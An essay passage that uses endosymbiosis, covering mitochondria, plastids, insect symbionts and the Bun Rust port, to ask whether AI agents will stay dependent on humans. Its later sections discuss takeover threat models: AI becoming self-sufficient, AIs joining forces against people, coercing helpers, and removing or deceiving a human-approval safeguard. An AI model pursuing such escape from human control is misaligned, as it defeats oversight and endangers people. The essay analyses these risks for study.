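*Paratrimastix* has SUF genes for building iron–sulphur clusters and no ISC system, but it still has its reduced mitochondrion. *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata* infers from this that the ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* acquired the SUF genes before they lost the organelle. Acquiring these genes therefore wasn't enough to make the mitochondrion dispensable.

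The organelle in *Paratrimastix* also breaks down the amino acid glycine, which supplies carbon for other reactions in the cell. Novák and colleagues think this was probably the last function to disappear before the oxymonads' ancestors lost the organelle completely. Once that function was gone, selection no longer preserved the organelle.

The SUF genes could have spread for reasons unrelated to losing mitochondria. Karnkowska and Hampl report suggestions that the system helps cells repair iron–sulphur proteins damaged by oxygen, or cope when iron is scarce. If so, the ancestors of oxymonads benefited from the new system while they still had mitochondria. As in the earlier calculation about return, a lineage is far more likely to complete several steps if it can keep each one as it arises.

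Other lineages that live with little oxygen have taken some of these steps but not all of them.

| Organism | How it builds iron–sulphur clusters | A function its organelle still has |
|---|---|---|
| *Giardia* | ISC system, in the organelle | Building the clusters |
| *Pygsuia biforma* | SUF system, in the organelle | Building the clusters |
| *Paratrimastix pyriformis* | SUF system, location unknown as of 2016 | Breaking down glycine |
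| *Entamoeba histolytica* | A third system, NIF, very likely in the cytosol | Making sulphur compounds |
| *Monocercomonoides exilis* | SUF system, in the cytosol | None, because it has no organelle |

A host can remain dependent on its organelle for a single function, even one that has nothing to do with why the partnership began. The organelle in *Entamoeba* makes no ATP and probably no iron–sulphur clusters, the two products biologists had thought most likely to make a mitochondrion indispensable. The parasite apparently keeps the organelle for sulphur compounds it needs to form cysts, the tough-walled form that spreads infection.

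*Giardia* may depend on its organelle to build iron–sulphur clusters only because it never acquired another way to make them. *Monocercomonoides* and *Entamoeba* show that a cell can build the clusters outside an organelle. Building them inside has no obvious advantage for *Giardia*, because no other proteins in its organelle use them. Karnkowska and Hampl regard the arrangement as a leftover from *Giardia*'s ancestors.

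### Losing the genome but keeping the organelle

*Henneguya salminicola*, a microscopic relative of jellyfish that lives as a parasite in salmon, still has mitochondria but has lost their genome. Yahalomi and colleagues reported this in *A cnidarian parasite of salmon (Myxozoa: Henneguya) lacks a mitochondrial genome* (2020). The same methods did detect a mitochondrial genome in a close relative, *Myxobolus squamalis*. *Henneguya* has also lost nearly all the nuclear genes for copying and reading mitochondrial DNA, and it can no longer use oxygen for respiration.

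*Henneguya* still has organelles descended from mitochondria, and many nuclear genes for their functions other than respiration. A mitochondrial genome mostly serves respiration, so it is useless once respiration stops. The other functions rely on imported proteins and can continue without the genome, and *Henneguya* apparently still needs some of them.

### Parasites and their plastids

The malaria parasite *Plasmodium* can't photosynthesise, but it has a plastid, called the apicoplast, which its ancestors acquired by taking in an alga that already had one. In 2011 Yeh and DeRisi tested what the parasite needs the apicoplast for while living in red blood cells (*Chemical Rescue of Malaria Parasites Lacking an Apicoplast Defines Organelle Function in Blood-Stage Plasmodium falciparum*).

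Some antibiotics kill malaria parasites by preventing the plastid from making its own proteins. Yeh and DeRisi gave these antibiotics to parasites cultured in red blood cells, along with isopentenyl pyrophosphate (IPP), a small molecule that cells use to build many larger ones. The parasites lost their plastids but continued to multiply. They died if the researchers stopped supplying IPP.

At this stage of its life, the parasite needs the plastid for just one chemical. That couldn't have been predicted from the hundreds of proteins that the nucleus encodes for the plastid. But the parasites without plastids were still not independent, because they relied on a chemical that they couldn't get in sufficient amounts from a patient's blood, and they couldn't make a new plastid. The experiment also doesn't cover the liver and mosquito stages, when the parasite may need the plastid for other things.

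Some parasites have lost their plastids in nature, though Karnkowska and Hampl knew of only two well-documented cases in 2016. *Cryptosporidium*, an intestinal parasite related to *Plasmodium*, survives without a plastid by relying on its host's metabolism. *Hematodinium*, a dinoflagellate that infects crabs and other crustaceans, kept its own versions of the necessary pathways in the cytosol.

*Hematodinium* helps explain why most cells with a plastid can't lose it. A cell that acquires a plastid may at first have two versions of a pathway, one in the plastid and one elsewhere, and it can lose either without harm. Oborník argues that an organelle's essential function results from such losses. The cell comes to need the plastid if it loses the version elsewhere, whereas losing the plastid's version makes it no more dependent than before.

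Suppose a cell can't live without five duplicated pathways and is equally likely to lose either version of each. Its chance of keeping all five of its own versions is 1 in 32, and if it loses even one, it can't discard the plastid. Real losses are unlikely to be this random, but the calculation shows how most lineages could become trapped even if losing the plastid's version were just as easy.

*Cryptosporidium* has also kept a very reduced mitochondrion. *Gregarine single-cell transcriptomics reveals differential mitochondrial remodeling and adaptation in apicomplexans* notes that two *Cryptosporidium* species still have a working iron–sulphur cluster (ISC) system. The parasite presumably can't take these clusters ready-made from its host, as it does other products. It could lose one organelle but not the other because the host supplied a substitute for only one.

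### Insects that lost or exchanged their symbionts

Insects have fewer known ways to escape dependence on their symbionts. The main possible case that Bennett and Moran mention is Typhlocybinae, a subfamily of leafhoppers that may have lost its symbionts when it changed its diet. Most leafhoppers drink sap, but these insects feed on parenchyma, the soft tissue inside leaves. Its cells contain more of the amino acids that sap lacks, so the leafhoppers would no longer have needed bacteria to make them.

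A better diet doesn't make up for the loss of *Buchnera* in aphids, or for the loss of bacteria that insects such as the leafhopper *Euscelis plebejus* need to develop normally. The ancestors of Typhlocybinae may never have depended on their symbionts for development, or they may have regained the ability to develop alone. We can't tell which from the living species. If the first explanation is right, a change of diet can free a host only before it becomes dependent in other ways.

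More often, an insect gets a new symbiont and remains just as dependent. In one group of spittlebugs, a newer bacterium has replaced *Zinderia*, which still lives in other spittlebugs. The newer bacterium occupies a different type of cell, so Bennett and Moran infer that the two once lived side by side, which would have let the hosts switch without a gap. In sharpshooters, a group of leafhoppers, the replacement can make more nutrients than the old symbiont could and may have helped its hosts move to less nutritious sap. Some scale insects have also replaced their ancestral symbionts, and the replacements' genomes have decayed in turn. In *Nutrient supplementation by genome-eroded Burkholderia symbionts of scale insects*, Michalik, Bauer and colleagues (2023) found that the *Burkholderia* bacteria in two species have genomes of only about 870,000 base pairs, the smallest known in that genus.

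An ordinary bacterium can evolve to take over part of a symbiont's role in about a year. The stinkbug *Plautia stali* needs *Pantoea* bacteria, which mothers smear on their eggs. In *Symbiotic Escherichia coli strains can better colonize host stinkbugs*, Cai, Moriyama and colleagues (2026) compared this native symbiont with *E. coli* that had evolved in stinkbugs in the laboratory for about a year. About 72% of young with the native symbiont reached adulthood, compared with 57% with the evolved *E. coli* and 4% with ordinary *E. coli*. Adults with the native symbiont laid about 300 eggs in 30 days, but those with the evolved strain laid fewer than 100. After accounting for deaths before adulthood, a newborn female would lay an average of about 215 eggs with the native symbiont and fewer than 57 with the evolved strain. Even so, the evolved *E. coli* usually displaced the native symbiont when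 newborns received equal numbers of both. A takeover should be harder in the wild, where the native symbiont would have a head start because mothers put it on the eggs.

### The function and the partner

These cases suggest that a host depends on what its partner does, and can lose or replace that partner if it gets the same function elsewhere or no longer needs it. But this idea is almost impossible to refute if we apply it only after a host has escaped, because any host that survives without its partner must have met one of those conditions.

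Experiments test the idea more fairly, because researchers can name the function first, supply it, and see whether the host survives. The idea holds for *Plasmodium* in red blood cells, and for the alga that can lose its nitroplast when it has enough nitrogen compounds. It fails for aphids if the named function is making amino acids. It can hold for aphids only if "function" includes everything their development has come to require from *Buchnera*, and nobody has a complete list of these needs. How easily a host can leave therefore depends on how many functions it needs from the partner and whether each has a substitute. The function that first made the partnership useful may be a poor guide to how easily the host can leave.

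Only the hosts escaped in these cases. When the ancestors of oxymonads lost their mitochondria, the mitochondria disappeared rather than becoming free-living bacteria again. Biologists know of no mitochondrion, plastid or severely reduced insect symbiont whose descendants returned to living independently. They should be able to recognise such a return, because the free-living descendant's closest relatives would all live inside hosts.

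Bennett, Kwak and Maynard (2024), in *Endosymbioses Have Shaped the Evolution of Biological Diversity and Complexity*, describe a similar imbalance in animals. Hosts may be able to drop or exchange their later symbionts, though not their mitochondria, while the symbionts' genomes and cell structures are "whittled away to eventual extinction or replacement". They attribute this partly to where the symbionts live, because a bacterium confined to specialised cells and passed only to its host's young has little or no control over its own reproduction.

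Some stinkbug symbionts are essential to their hosts but can still live outside them, like the bacteria of the tubeworm *Riftia*. In the stinkbug *Plautia stali*, the native symbiont on the Japanese mainland has a reduced genome, and researchers can't grow it outside the insect. On Japan's southwestern islands, some insects of the same species rely on other *Pantoea* strains that grow readily on laboratory plates. Both groups of insects need their bacteria, so the difference lies in what each bacterium has lost. The evolved *E. coli* also still grows on plates, although its colonies are smaller than the ordinary strain's, possibly because adapting to the insect slowed its growth outside.

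### The partnerships that ended

Keeling and colleagues subtitled their introduction to the Sackler colloquium papers "Survival of the luckiest". Luck matters here because biologists mostly study the partnerships that lasted. If many others began in much the same way and then ended, the survivors could make permanence look more common than it is.

Suppose each partnership has a 1% chance of ending in any million years, either because the host loses the partner or because both die out. Of 1,000 such partnerships, about 366 would last 100 million years. If the chance were 5%, about six in 1,000 would last that long, so 62,000 partnerships would leave about 367 survivors. A biologist who could see only the survivors could not tell these two histories apart without knowing how many partnerships had formed.

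Old partnerships can also seem especially hard to leave because less stable ones have already ended, so this pattern alone doesn't show that partnerships become harder to leave with time. Suppose 500 partnerships have a 1% chance of ending in each million years and another 500 have a 5% chance. After 100 million years, about 183 of the more stable partnerships remain, but only about three of the others. The more stable ones have gone from half of the total to 98%, even though none became harder to leave as it aged.

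Survivorship can't be the whole explanation, because biologists have other evidence that partners lose their independence after they join. *Buchnera* strains in different aphids have lost different genes since their common ancestor, and Jeon's amoebae became dependent on their bacteria within a few years. Survivorship affects estimates of how often partners become dependent much more than it affects the evidence that some do.

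Nobody knows how many partnerships have begun. Steven Ball and colleagues point out in *Comptes Rendus Biologies* that bacteria commonly live inside invertebrates and protists, whereas mitochondria and plastids each came from a single event, apart from a later one in *Paulinella*. Bennett, Kwak and Maynard estimate that endosymbiosis arose separately about 50 or more times in Hemiptera, the insect order that includes aphids and cicadas. That count is probably too low, because a partnership that died out with all its hosts would have left no living insects to examine.

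Escapes are also easy to miss, because an insect that has lost its symbionts may look like one whose ancestors never had any. Biologists can usually recognise the loss only if close relatives still have the symbiont. The same problem made the Archezoa hypothesis plausible for so long, because a cell that had almost lost its mitochondria looked like one that had never had them.

The evidence is better for mitochondria after they were established. The last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes had them, so every eukaryotic lineage since then could have lost them. Some that did may have died out without a trace. Many living eukaryotes in low-oxygen habitats have greatly reduced mitochondria, but only the oxymonads are known to have lost them completely.

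## Whether AI agents could become bound to humans in the same way

AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little step-by-step direction. So far they depend on people to make their chips, supply their electricity and repair the buildings that house them. In an older post, the research group AI Impacts concluded that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would "likely doom itself".

That need might protect people if it became permanent, as the mitochondrion's need for its cell did. The case for permanence has five premises:

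1. AI agents now need humans.
2. During a long association with humans, they lose the means of independence or never acquire them.
3. They can't gain those means piece by piece.
4. Nothing else can supply what humans supply.
5. They need humans themselves, and not just things that humans have made.

The argument fails if any one of these is false. Mitochondria meet all five conditions, with their host cells in place of humans.

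### What AI systems still need people for

Biologists test whether a host needs its symbiont by removing it. In the essay *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes a similar test for AI. She calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. The population includes the chips, power plants, factories and robots that the software relies on. To keep running, the AI systems would have to maintain and replace their power supply, chips and buildings. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. No AI system comes close to doing all this today.

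In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when that will change. Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Lee is a journalist who covers AI and robotics. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agrees. She says she doesn't know the real number and would like someone to map the whole chain of production.

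Chip making is the clearest example of work that needs people with rare skills. Epoch AI, a research institute, explains that most companies that design AI chips don't try to learn how to make them and instead send their designs to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total* reports that TSMC is short of workers and is turning to robots and AI to keep growing. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Much of what the workers know, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong, isn't in the textbooks.

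Data centres, the buildings that hold the chips, need far fewer people. ACS's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs* cites an estimate that an AI data centre typically employs 15 to 300 people. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, which will cost about US$50 billion, should create 7,500 jobs during construction but only 1,000 permanent ones. In IT Brew's *How automation is changing the human element in data centers* (2026), an executive at a data company describes these buildings as mostly automated, with people supervising and handling unusual events. Some of that supervision is now remote, and about 11% of job advertisements for data-centre technicians and engineers were for remote work in 2025, up from 6% a year earlier.

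Robots are taking over some of the physical work too. In *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities*, Jacobs describes four-legged robots that patrol the halls and alert staff to leaks or overheating equipment. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* reports that Meta is testing machines that connect network cables and switch servers off and on. The headline's claim that they could replace up to 80% of human work seems to come from one worker's fears, and the tests don't establish it.

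AI systems also need electricity from power plants that people run, and they need legal permission. Gergely mentions in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that US export controls had put Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic, out of action. Nothing was physically wrong with the model, but a government had the authority to stop people from using it, and the company complied.

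So the first premise is true today, though the amount of human work varies greatly from one part of the chain to another.

### A need that did not come from loss

Unlike the ancestors of mitochondria, AI systems have never lived independently, so their present need for people isn't the result of a long association. In terms of the imaginary host, an AI's fitness without its partner was zero from the start and can't fall further, so we can't detect entrenchment by looking for a growing loss of fitness. It is more useful to ask whether independence is becoming harder or easier for AI systems to reach.

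Most of the conditions that made it harder for insect symbionts to reverse their dependence are absent for AI agents. *Buchnera* decayed in small, isolated populations that got no genes from other bacteria, whereas AI developers constantly borrow from one another. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects companies with weaker designs to copy stronger ones, and notes that even a model trained from scratch reuses successful designs and data. In this respect, AI systems are more like the *Wolbachia* of insects, which often exchange genes, than like *Buchnera*. Muller's ratchet also requires the best members of a population to disappear permanently, but a company that finds its new model worse than the old one can go back to the stored copy.

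One condition does hold, in that people are always present, so nothing regularly tests whether AI systems could manage without them. In a host, a partner's constant presence would be enough to let unused abilities decay. But an ability to do human work would get plenty of use, because employers pay for it. By Morris and colleagues' rule, a microbe gains from giving up a function only if its neighbours supply almost all it needs and it loses almost nothing by relying on them. Human labour is expensive and, as TSMC's shortage of workers shows, often scarce, so companies have a reason to build machines that replace it.

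That reason may weaken before automation is complete. Lee expects companies to use specialised robots for 95% to 99% of a job and hire people for the rest, such as carrying parts to the robot or repairing it. If machines did 99% of the work of making each chip, the same number of people could make a hundred times as many chips, so an AI industry that grew a hundredfold would still need as many people as before. If those people cost much less than a robot that could do the last 1%, companies would have little reason to develop one.

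This is the best argument that AI systems might never acquire the means of independence. But in the Planned Obsolescence essay, Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own operations as soon as AI can do the work, because that would make them faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay automation by more than a couple of years. Both arguments are forecasts about what will be profitable, and neither relies on anything like genetic decay.

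### Gaining abilities in steps

A lineage can return to independence far more quickly if it can keep each recovered ability until it recovers the next. Automation usually works this way. A company that automates one task saves money immediately, whether or not it automates the others, and can use the improvement in every new factory or model.

Software also has the advantage that developers can copy, store, retrain and redesign it. They can plan ahead too, keeping a useless intermediate stage because it leads to something valuable, which natural selection can't do. A recent software project shows how much difference this makes.

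Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the language Zig. By 2026 it had reached 535,496 lines, and many of its crashes came from mistakes in managing memory by hand. Another language, Rust, catches many such mistakes before a program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says the choice of language was "a one-way decision" for a project like this until very recently. He estimates that translating Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, with no time for other improvements. The realistic alternative was to stay with Zig and fix the bugs one by one.

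The choice of Zig became entrenched in the biological sense. It was easy to undo on the first day, and each line written afterwards made it harder. Sumner undid it in 11 days, using up to 64 copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at once.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express patterns from Zig in Rust, then tried the method on three of Bun's 1,448 files. One copy of Claude translated a file, two others searched the result for mistakes, and another made the corrections. About two minutes into the first full run, the copies started undoing one another's work, so Sumner had the instructions changed. When they had translated everything, none of it worked. He then ran more rounds of repairs until the new version passed all of Bun's tests, which make roughly a million checks. At the model's public prices, the work before the final merge would have cost about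 $165,000.

A living lineage could not have passed through a stage like the half-finished translation, because selection would have removed it while its program did nothing. Sumner could keep the useless draft because he expected it to work later and Bun's users still had the old version.

Sumner isn't neutral, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He also used a version of Claude that the company had not yet released. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) independently checked the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on his own computer and found the names of 563 Rust files from the new Bun. This confirms that the new version is in use, but not how long it took to write or what it cost.

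The port also relied on Bun's unusually good tests, which were written in a third language and so worked on both the old version and the new one. They still missed at least 19 faults that the team found and fixed later. One fault came from a line of code that checked a condition and also did some necessary work. Zig always ran the line, but Rust left it out of the finished program, so the work was not done. Similarly, some of what aphids need from *Buchnera* becomes apparent only when the bacteria are gone.

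The port didn't make any AI system independent of people. Sumner chose the goal, watched the process and decided when the result was good enough. Bun moved from one human-made language to another, and it still uses large pieces of software in C and C++. The case shows only that AI can make a technical commitment much easier to undo. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Willison quotes, makes the same point, saying that programming languages "used to be LOCK IN". He adds that Rust is now expendable too, since Bun could move to another language just as quickly.

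### Factories are harder than software

A chip factory doesn't have a million automatic checks, and its owner can't restore yesterday's copy if a change goes wrong. If workers' knowledge exists only in their heads, nobody can translate it file by file.

Lee's example of chip workers suddenly vanishing shows how much the industry depends on them now. It is weaker evidence about whether companies could replace them gradually, while they are still there to teach their replacements. Cotra expects developers to train AI systems on the workers' tasks because that would be profitable. She also expects future systems to be better at working out unfamiliar tasks from textbooks and by trial and error.

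Lee's stronger objection is about robots' bodies. Human hands sense touch and control force very precisely, and human bodies can work for decades and heal from small injuries. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out would be a poor replacement. He also points out that Starship's delivery robots, which are simple boxes on wheels, still aren't common, even though they already seemed to work well when he saw them six years earlier. Cotra thinks poor control software holds robots back more than poor bodies do.

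In their debate, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and has a median estimate of 50 years. Both forecasts imply that AI will probably stop depending on humans eventually. The dependence would be permanent only if self-sufficient AI never arrived, and Lee gives that a 10% or 20% chance. He also describes a gradual process in which machines take over more and more of each job. He doubts that the last steps will come soon, but doesn't claim that the earlier ones are useless without them.

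### What only humans can supply

Hosts have escaped dependence on a partner when something else performed the function they needed from it. Whether AI systems could escape dependence on humans in the same way depends on how we describe what humans give them. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) lists data, energy, maintenance, evaluation, legal permission and social legitimacy among the things humans provide.

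Energy and maintenance are physical services. A power plant runs the same whether a person or a machine adjusts its valves. Lee raises the possibility that human bodies will always be better at some tasks, just as no aircraft can land on a branch as efficiently as a bird. Cotra answers that AI systems might bypass humanoid robots by developing machines closer to living cells. This is speculative, since nobody has built such machines, but it is also hard to name a physical task that only a human could ever do.

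Legal permission and social legitimacy consist of people agreeing to something, so by definition no machine can supply them. But an AI system needs people's consent only as long as they can enforce a refusal, for example by cutting off its electricity. A mitochondrion depends on its host without any enforcement, because it stops working without the host's proteins.

An AI system depends on people for evaluation only if it is supposed to serve them. It then needs some way to find out what they want, and they are the authority on that.

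Some of the other contributions are things that humans have already made. Malaria parasites could live without their plastid as long as they had its product. Similarly, an AI system can use human writing after its authors have died, and a trained model keeps what it learned from that writing. An AI that ran on a solar-powered chip, and had robots to collect more chips and solar panels from abandoned buildings, wouldn't need anyone to run a power grid. It would need a new source of chips only when the old ones ran out.

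The last two premises are therefore hard to satisfy together. AI systems need chips and electricity to run, but something other than people could probably supply them. Only people can give consent, but AI systems can run without it unless someone stops them.

### Selection against ties to humans

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, goes further and argues that evolution would break such ties. He points out that natural selection needs only variants, some similarity between one generation and the next, and differences in how widely the variants spread, so it can happen without genes or reproduction. AI systems meet these conditions, since companies build many kinds, base new ones on old ones, and adopt some more than others.

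He then argues that competition between companies and between countries favours the most effective systems, so a system that has to wait for a person will lose ground to one that doesn't. He considers several ways cooperation evolves in nature and concludes that most won't help people. Partners exchange favours only while each has something to offer, and humans may eventually have very little to offer a far more capable AI. Groups of cooperators can outcompete other groups, but a group of AIs and humans would beat a group of AIs alone only if the humans made it more effective.

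Hendrycks sees a use for symbiosis between humans and AI systems. He proposes that cooperating AI systems could restrain dangerous ones, but this creates a risk that they will join forces against people. To prevent that, he suggests making the spread of AI systems depend heavily on humans, perhaps by programming them to work properly only if people are doing well. He calls this "an artificial imposition" and expects AI systems to evolve a way around it eventually, but it might still help until people have a better idea of what to do next.

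His example of an unequal but lasting symbiosis is the reef-building coral and its algae. He could have taken the comparison further. Corals keep their algae short of nitrogen, so the algae don't control the arrangement even though they contribute the most to it. If humans are like the coral, their position depends much more on controlling something that AI systems need than on how useful they are in other ways.

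### Conditional mutualism

Chakraborty accepts that humans and AI systems won't stay on good terms automatically, but he thinks institutions could keep the relationship beneficial to both. He calls this "conditional mutualism under governance". In ecology, a mutualism can become exploitation when conditions change, and the same could happen between people and AI. To prevent this, institutions would have to use measures such as monitoring, audits, gradual release of new systems and the ability to reverse a decision.

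He expresses this as a mathematical model. It tracks the resources, trust and social acceptance of each human and AI, and the development of each AI. Mutual benefit pushes these values up, while governance, penalties for conflict and natural limits on growth hold them back. Chakraborty proves that the system always settles into the same state, wherever it starts, if

smallest eigenvalue of (*Q* + *γG* + *λK*) > *δ* × largest eigenvalue of *M*

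*Q* stands for the limits on growth, *G* for governance, *K* for the penalties on conflict and *M* for mutual benefit. The Greek letters weight each term. An eigenvalue measures how strongly a set of linked effects acts in a particular direction, so the condition roughly means that the weakest restraint must be stronger than the strongest mutual reinforcement. More governance makes this easier to meet, while more mutual benefit makes it harder because each side's growth then drives the other's.

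Chakraborty also simulated a simpler version of the model. The indices in the table compare the simulations with one another and don't measure anything in a real society.

| Governance in the simulation | Coexistence index | Domination by AI | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| None | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
| Excessive | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.207 |

He then varied the starting levels of AI development and governance across 1,225 combinations. About 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7% to a state in which both sides were stuck with few benefits. The outcome depended mostly on how advanced AI was at the start.

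The proof's condition for stability can't hold in the simulation, because the proof describes a system that reaches the same state from every starting point and the simulated one doesn't. The formal model also assumes much of the cooperation that it would need to explain. In the model, society always moves in the direction that most increases a score that adds safety, mutual benefit and reversibility and subtracts conflict. In reality, companies and countries pursue their own interests, and the outcome may lower that score.

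### How each could answer the other

Hendrycks could reply that selection works against impositions like governance. In Chakraborty's formal model, governance is a fixed term, so nobody can gain an advantage by escaping it. In practice, a company that ignored the rules or a country that relaxed them might develop AI faster, and others might follow. The system could then move towards the outcome of the simulation without governance, in which AI dominates.

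Chakraborty's best answer is that institutions help determine which AI systems spread. Cutting ties with people is a disadvantage if institutions withhold chips, electricity and customers from systems that do it. Legumes similarly give fewer resources to less cooperative rhizobia. Hendrycks's claim that humans hold AI back also applies only to AI that can manage without them, since any other system that cut its ties with people would stop running.

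The disagreement depends on how much output companies lose by keeping people involved and how likely they are to be caught if they don't. Suppose a rule that keeps people involved lowers a company's output by 5%, and a company caught breaking the rule loses everything. Breaking the rule leaves a company worse off on average if inspectors catch more than 5% of offenders. If AI became so fast that waiting for people halved output, inspectors would have to catch more than half of offenders to have the same effect.

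Governance can outweigh the selection that Hendrycks describes, but enforcing it gets harder as AI systems need people less. Chakraborty's argument is stronger while humans still control what AI needs, but Hendrycks's is stronger over the long run. Neither argument supports the idea that the tie between AI and humans would maintain itself.

### What could make a tie last

In the biological cases, vertical transmission kept the same partners together for millions of years. For AI, joint inheritance would mean that a system could be copied only through particular people, for instance when their children inherited it. This would be a step towards a human–AI individual, but nothing like it exists now. A company can copy a model without involving its users, and users can switch to another company's model at any time. In Lynch and colleagues' model, that kind of movement between hosts favours selfish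 symbionts. Joint inheritance would also have to stop copies of an AI from competing with each other in ways that harm the people they belong to.

A tie could also last if humans had a function that nothing else could perform. Machines seem likely to take over physical functions eventually, even delicate work with the hands. Nothing can substitute for human consent, but consent has to be backed by power. An AI's own purpose is a more promising basis for a lasting tie. A system that aims to help people can't achieve that aim without them, even if it could survive alone. This tie would last only if later versions kept the same aim.

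The remaining possibility is to build the dependence into AI agents, as Hendrycks suggests. The wasp *Asobara tabida* is a rough parallel, if it needs the bacterium *Wolbachia* only for an antidote to the poison that *Wolbachia* itself makes. An AI that stopped working without a signal from a human would similarly have its other abilities intact, and removing that one safeguard would end the dependence.

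Engineers could make such a safeguard harder to remove by having many other things rely on it. Hendrycks notes that early design choices can become embedded in a technology, as when the internet's designers didn't plan for security and left others to patch it for decades. The same process could benefit people. If power suppliers, banks and other software all refused to deal with an AI that lacked current human approval, it would have to replace or deceive all of them to operate without it. The Bun port suggests that AI may be able to undo the software dependencies quickly. Those held by separate institutions would be harder to undo, since no single engineer could rewrite them.

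Institutions would still have to maintain conditional mutualism, which is meant to keep the relationship good for both sides. Chakraborty wouldn't want it to be irreversible in any case, because he values the ability to reverse decisions and leave harmful arrangements.

### Temporary and entrenched needs

A need can be complete and still be temporary. It is entrenched only if later developments make it harder to end. Cotra proposes a measurement that could help distinguish a temporary need for people from an entrenched one in AI's case. She would map every step in the production of AI, count the people needed to sustain existing systems, and track that number over time.

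The total amount of human work could be misleading on its own. As Lee's example of 99% automation suggests, it might stay the same while AI production grew a hundredfold, even though each system needed far less human work. A fall in the number of people per system would suggest that the need for them is temporary. Signs that the dependence is becoming entrenched would include new systems that rely on people for tasks machines used to do, or equipment that gets harder to run without people.

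Some entrenchment of the second kind already exists, because people have designed most of the world's machines for human hands. Lee suggests that robots with clumsy hands might still manage if someone redesigned those machines with bigger knobs, but each new machine built for people makes that redesign more expensive. This cost may not keep growing, though. Companies that expect to use robots can design new equipment for them, as factory builders already do when they bolt a robot arm to the floor.

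Evidence from data centres suggests that AI's need for humans is temporary, since operators are moving people off site and testing robots for the remaining work. But data centres employ only a small part of the people who sustain AI, and mines, power grids and chip factories may not follow the same pattern.

Cotra's count would also show how much AI systems' need for human work protects people in general. AI systems that needed the work of tens of millions of people would have to keep a large part of the world economy going. If they needed only a few hundred or a few thousand, she warns, they might get by with a small group of coerced or willing helpers. AI systems could then remain completely dependent on humans without needing the vast majority of them.

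## Whether humans would be the partner that cannot leave

AI's need for people may be temporary, but people could come to need AI in the meantime. Dependence often falls mainly on one partner, as in the *Paramecium* strain that dies without its algae even though the algae can grow alone. Humans are also more like the mitochondrion's ancestor than AI is, because humans lived independently before the partnership began and could lose that independence. Researchers can look for this loss by testing how well people now manage without AI.

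### A human–AI individual

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed in a 2025 opinion piece, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, that humans and AI might become a single individual through an evolutionary transition in individuality. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they see. AI systems already influence people's choice of partner, careers and access to education. People train AI, which then changes how people behave. The more people rely on AI to remember, decide and coordinate, the harder it may become to function without it. In the combined individual, humans would provide reproduction and energy, and AI would be the centre for information.

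These signs are evidence of influence and reliance, which aren't enough to make a new individual. For selection to act on human–AI combinations, they would have to differ from one another, produce new combinations that resemble them, and differ in how many they produce. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes three routes by which humans and AI might approach these conditions. "Autogenic" means that a lineage generates the new component itself, as humans made AI, instead of merging with a separate lineage.

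On the first route, AI becomes a lasting part of society's infrastructure. It doesn't reproduce, but developers keep retraining it, and it influences how people communicate and make decisions. People who fit in well with it might leave more descendants. Rainey thinks today's large language models broadly match this description. This changes selection on humans but doesn't create a new individual, because humans and AI don't reproduce as a unit. Rainey describes a borderline case in which institutions allow people to have children only in conjunction with particular AI systems.

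The second route requires AI systems that copy themselves, vary and evolve as lineages of their own, and then form partnerships with people that help both reproduce. Rainey points to digital organisms and autonomous agents as early work in this direction. The AI lineages' interests could still diverge from people's, so the partnership would need something like the sanctions that legumes use against less cooperative bacteria. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt says it is still unclear how humans and replicating AI lineages could come to evolve in this way.

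Businesses vary and compete, but they don't normally produce offspring that resemble them. Rainey suggests that this could change if a company stored its routines, knowledge, training and decision-making in an AI system that could be copied to a new site, where it would recruit new staff. Competition would then favour the businesses that copied themselves most reliably, and these would tend to hire and keep people who complied with the AI. Companies already put some of their knowledge into AI systems, but a business that reproduces like this remains hypothetical.

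The third route is inheritance from parents to children. This would happen without AI entering human genes if, under a stable rule, each child received an AI system derived from its parents' systems, including what those systems had learned. Some families already hand down phones, or set up a child's device with the parents' apps and subscriptions. But no general rule keeps the same human and AI lineages together. A company can also update the model on millions of devices at once, which would erase many of the inherited differences that selection depends on.

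### How quickly inheritance could bind people to AI

Rainey first set out the inheritance route in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), where he imagined a law requiring everyone to have an AI device and to pass its contents to their children. He accepts that people wouldn't fully depend on their devices at the start, but he expects selection on the pairs of person and device to produce that dependence rapidly and eventually to make the law unnecessary.

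He illustrates the effect of an outside rule with an experiment on bacteria. Researchers put two strains of one species, which differed only in whether they glowed red or green, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they picked 30 wells and used each to start two new ones. When they picked at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they picked the wells with the most even mixture, both strains persisted. Selection had acted on whole communities, although neither strain had evolved to reproduce with the other.

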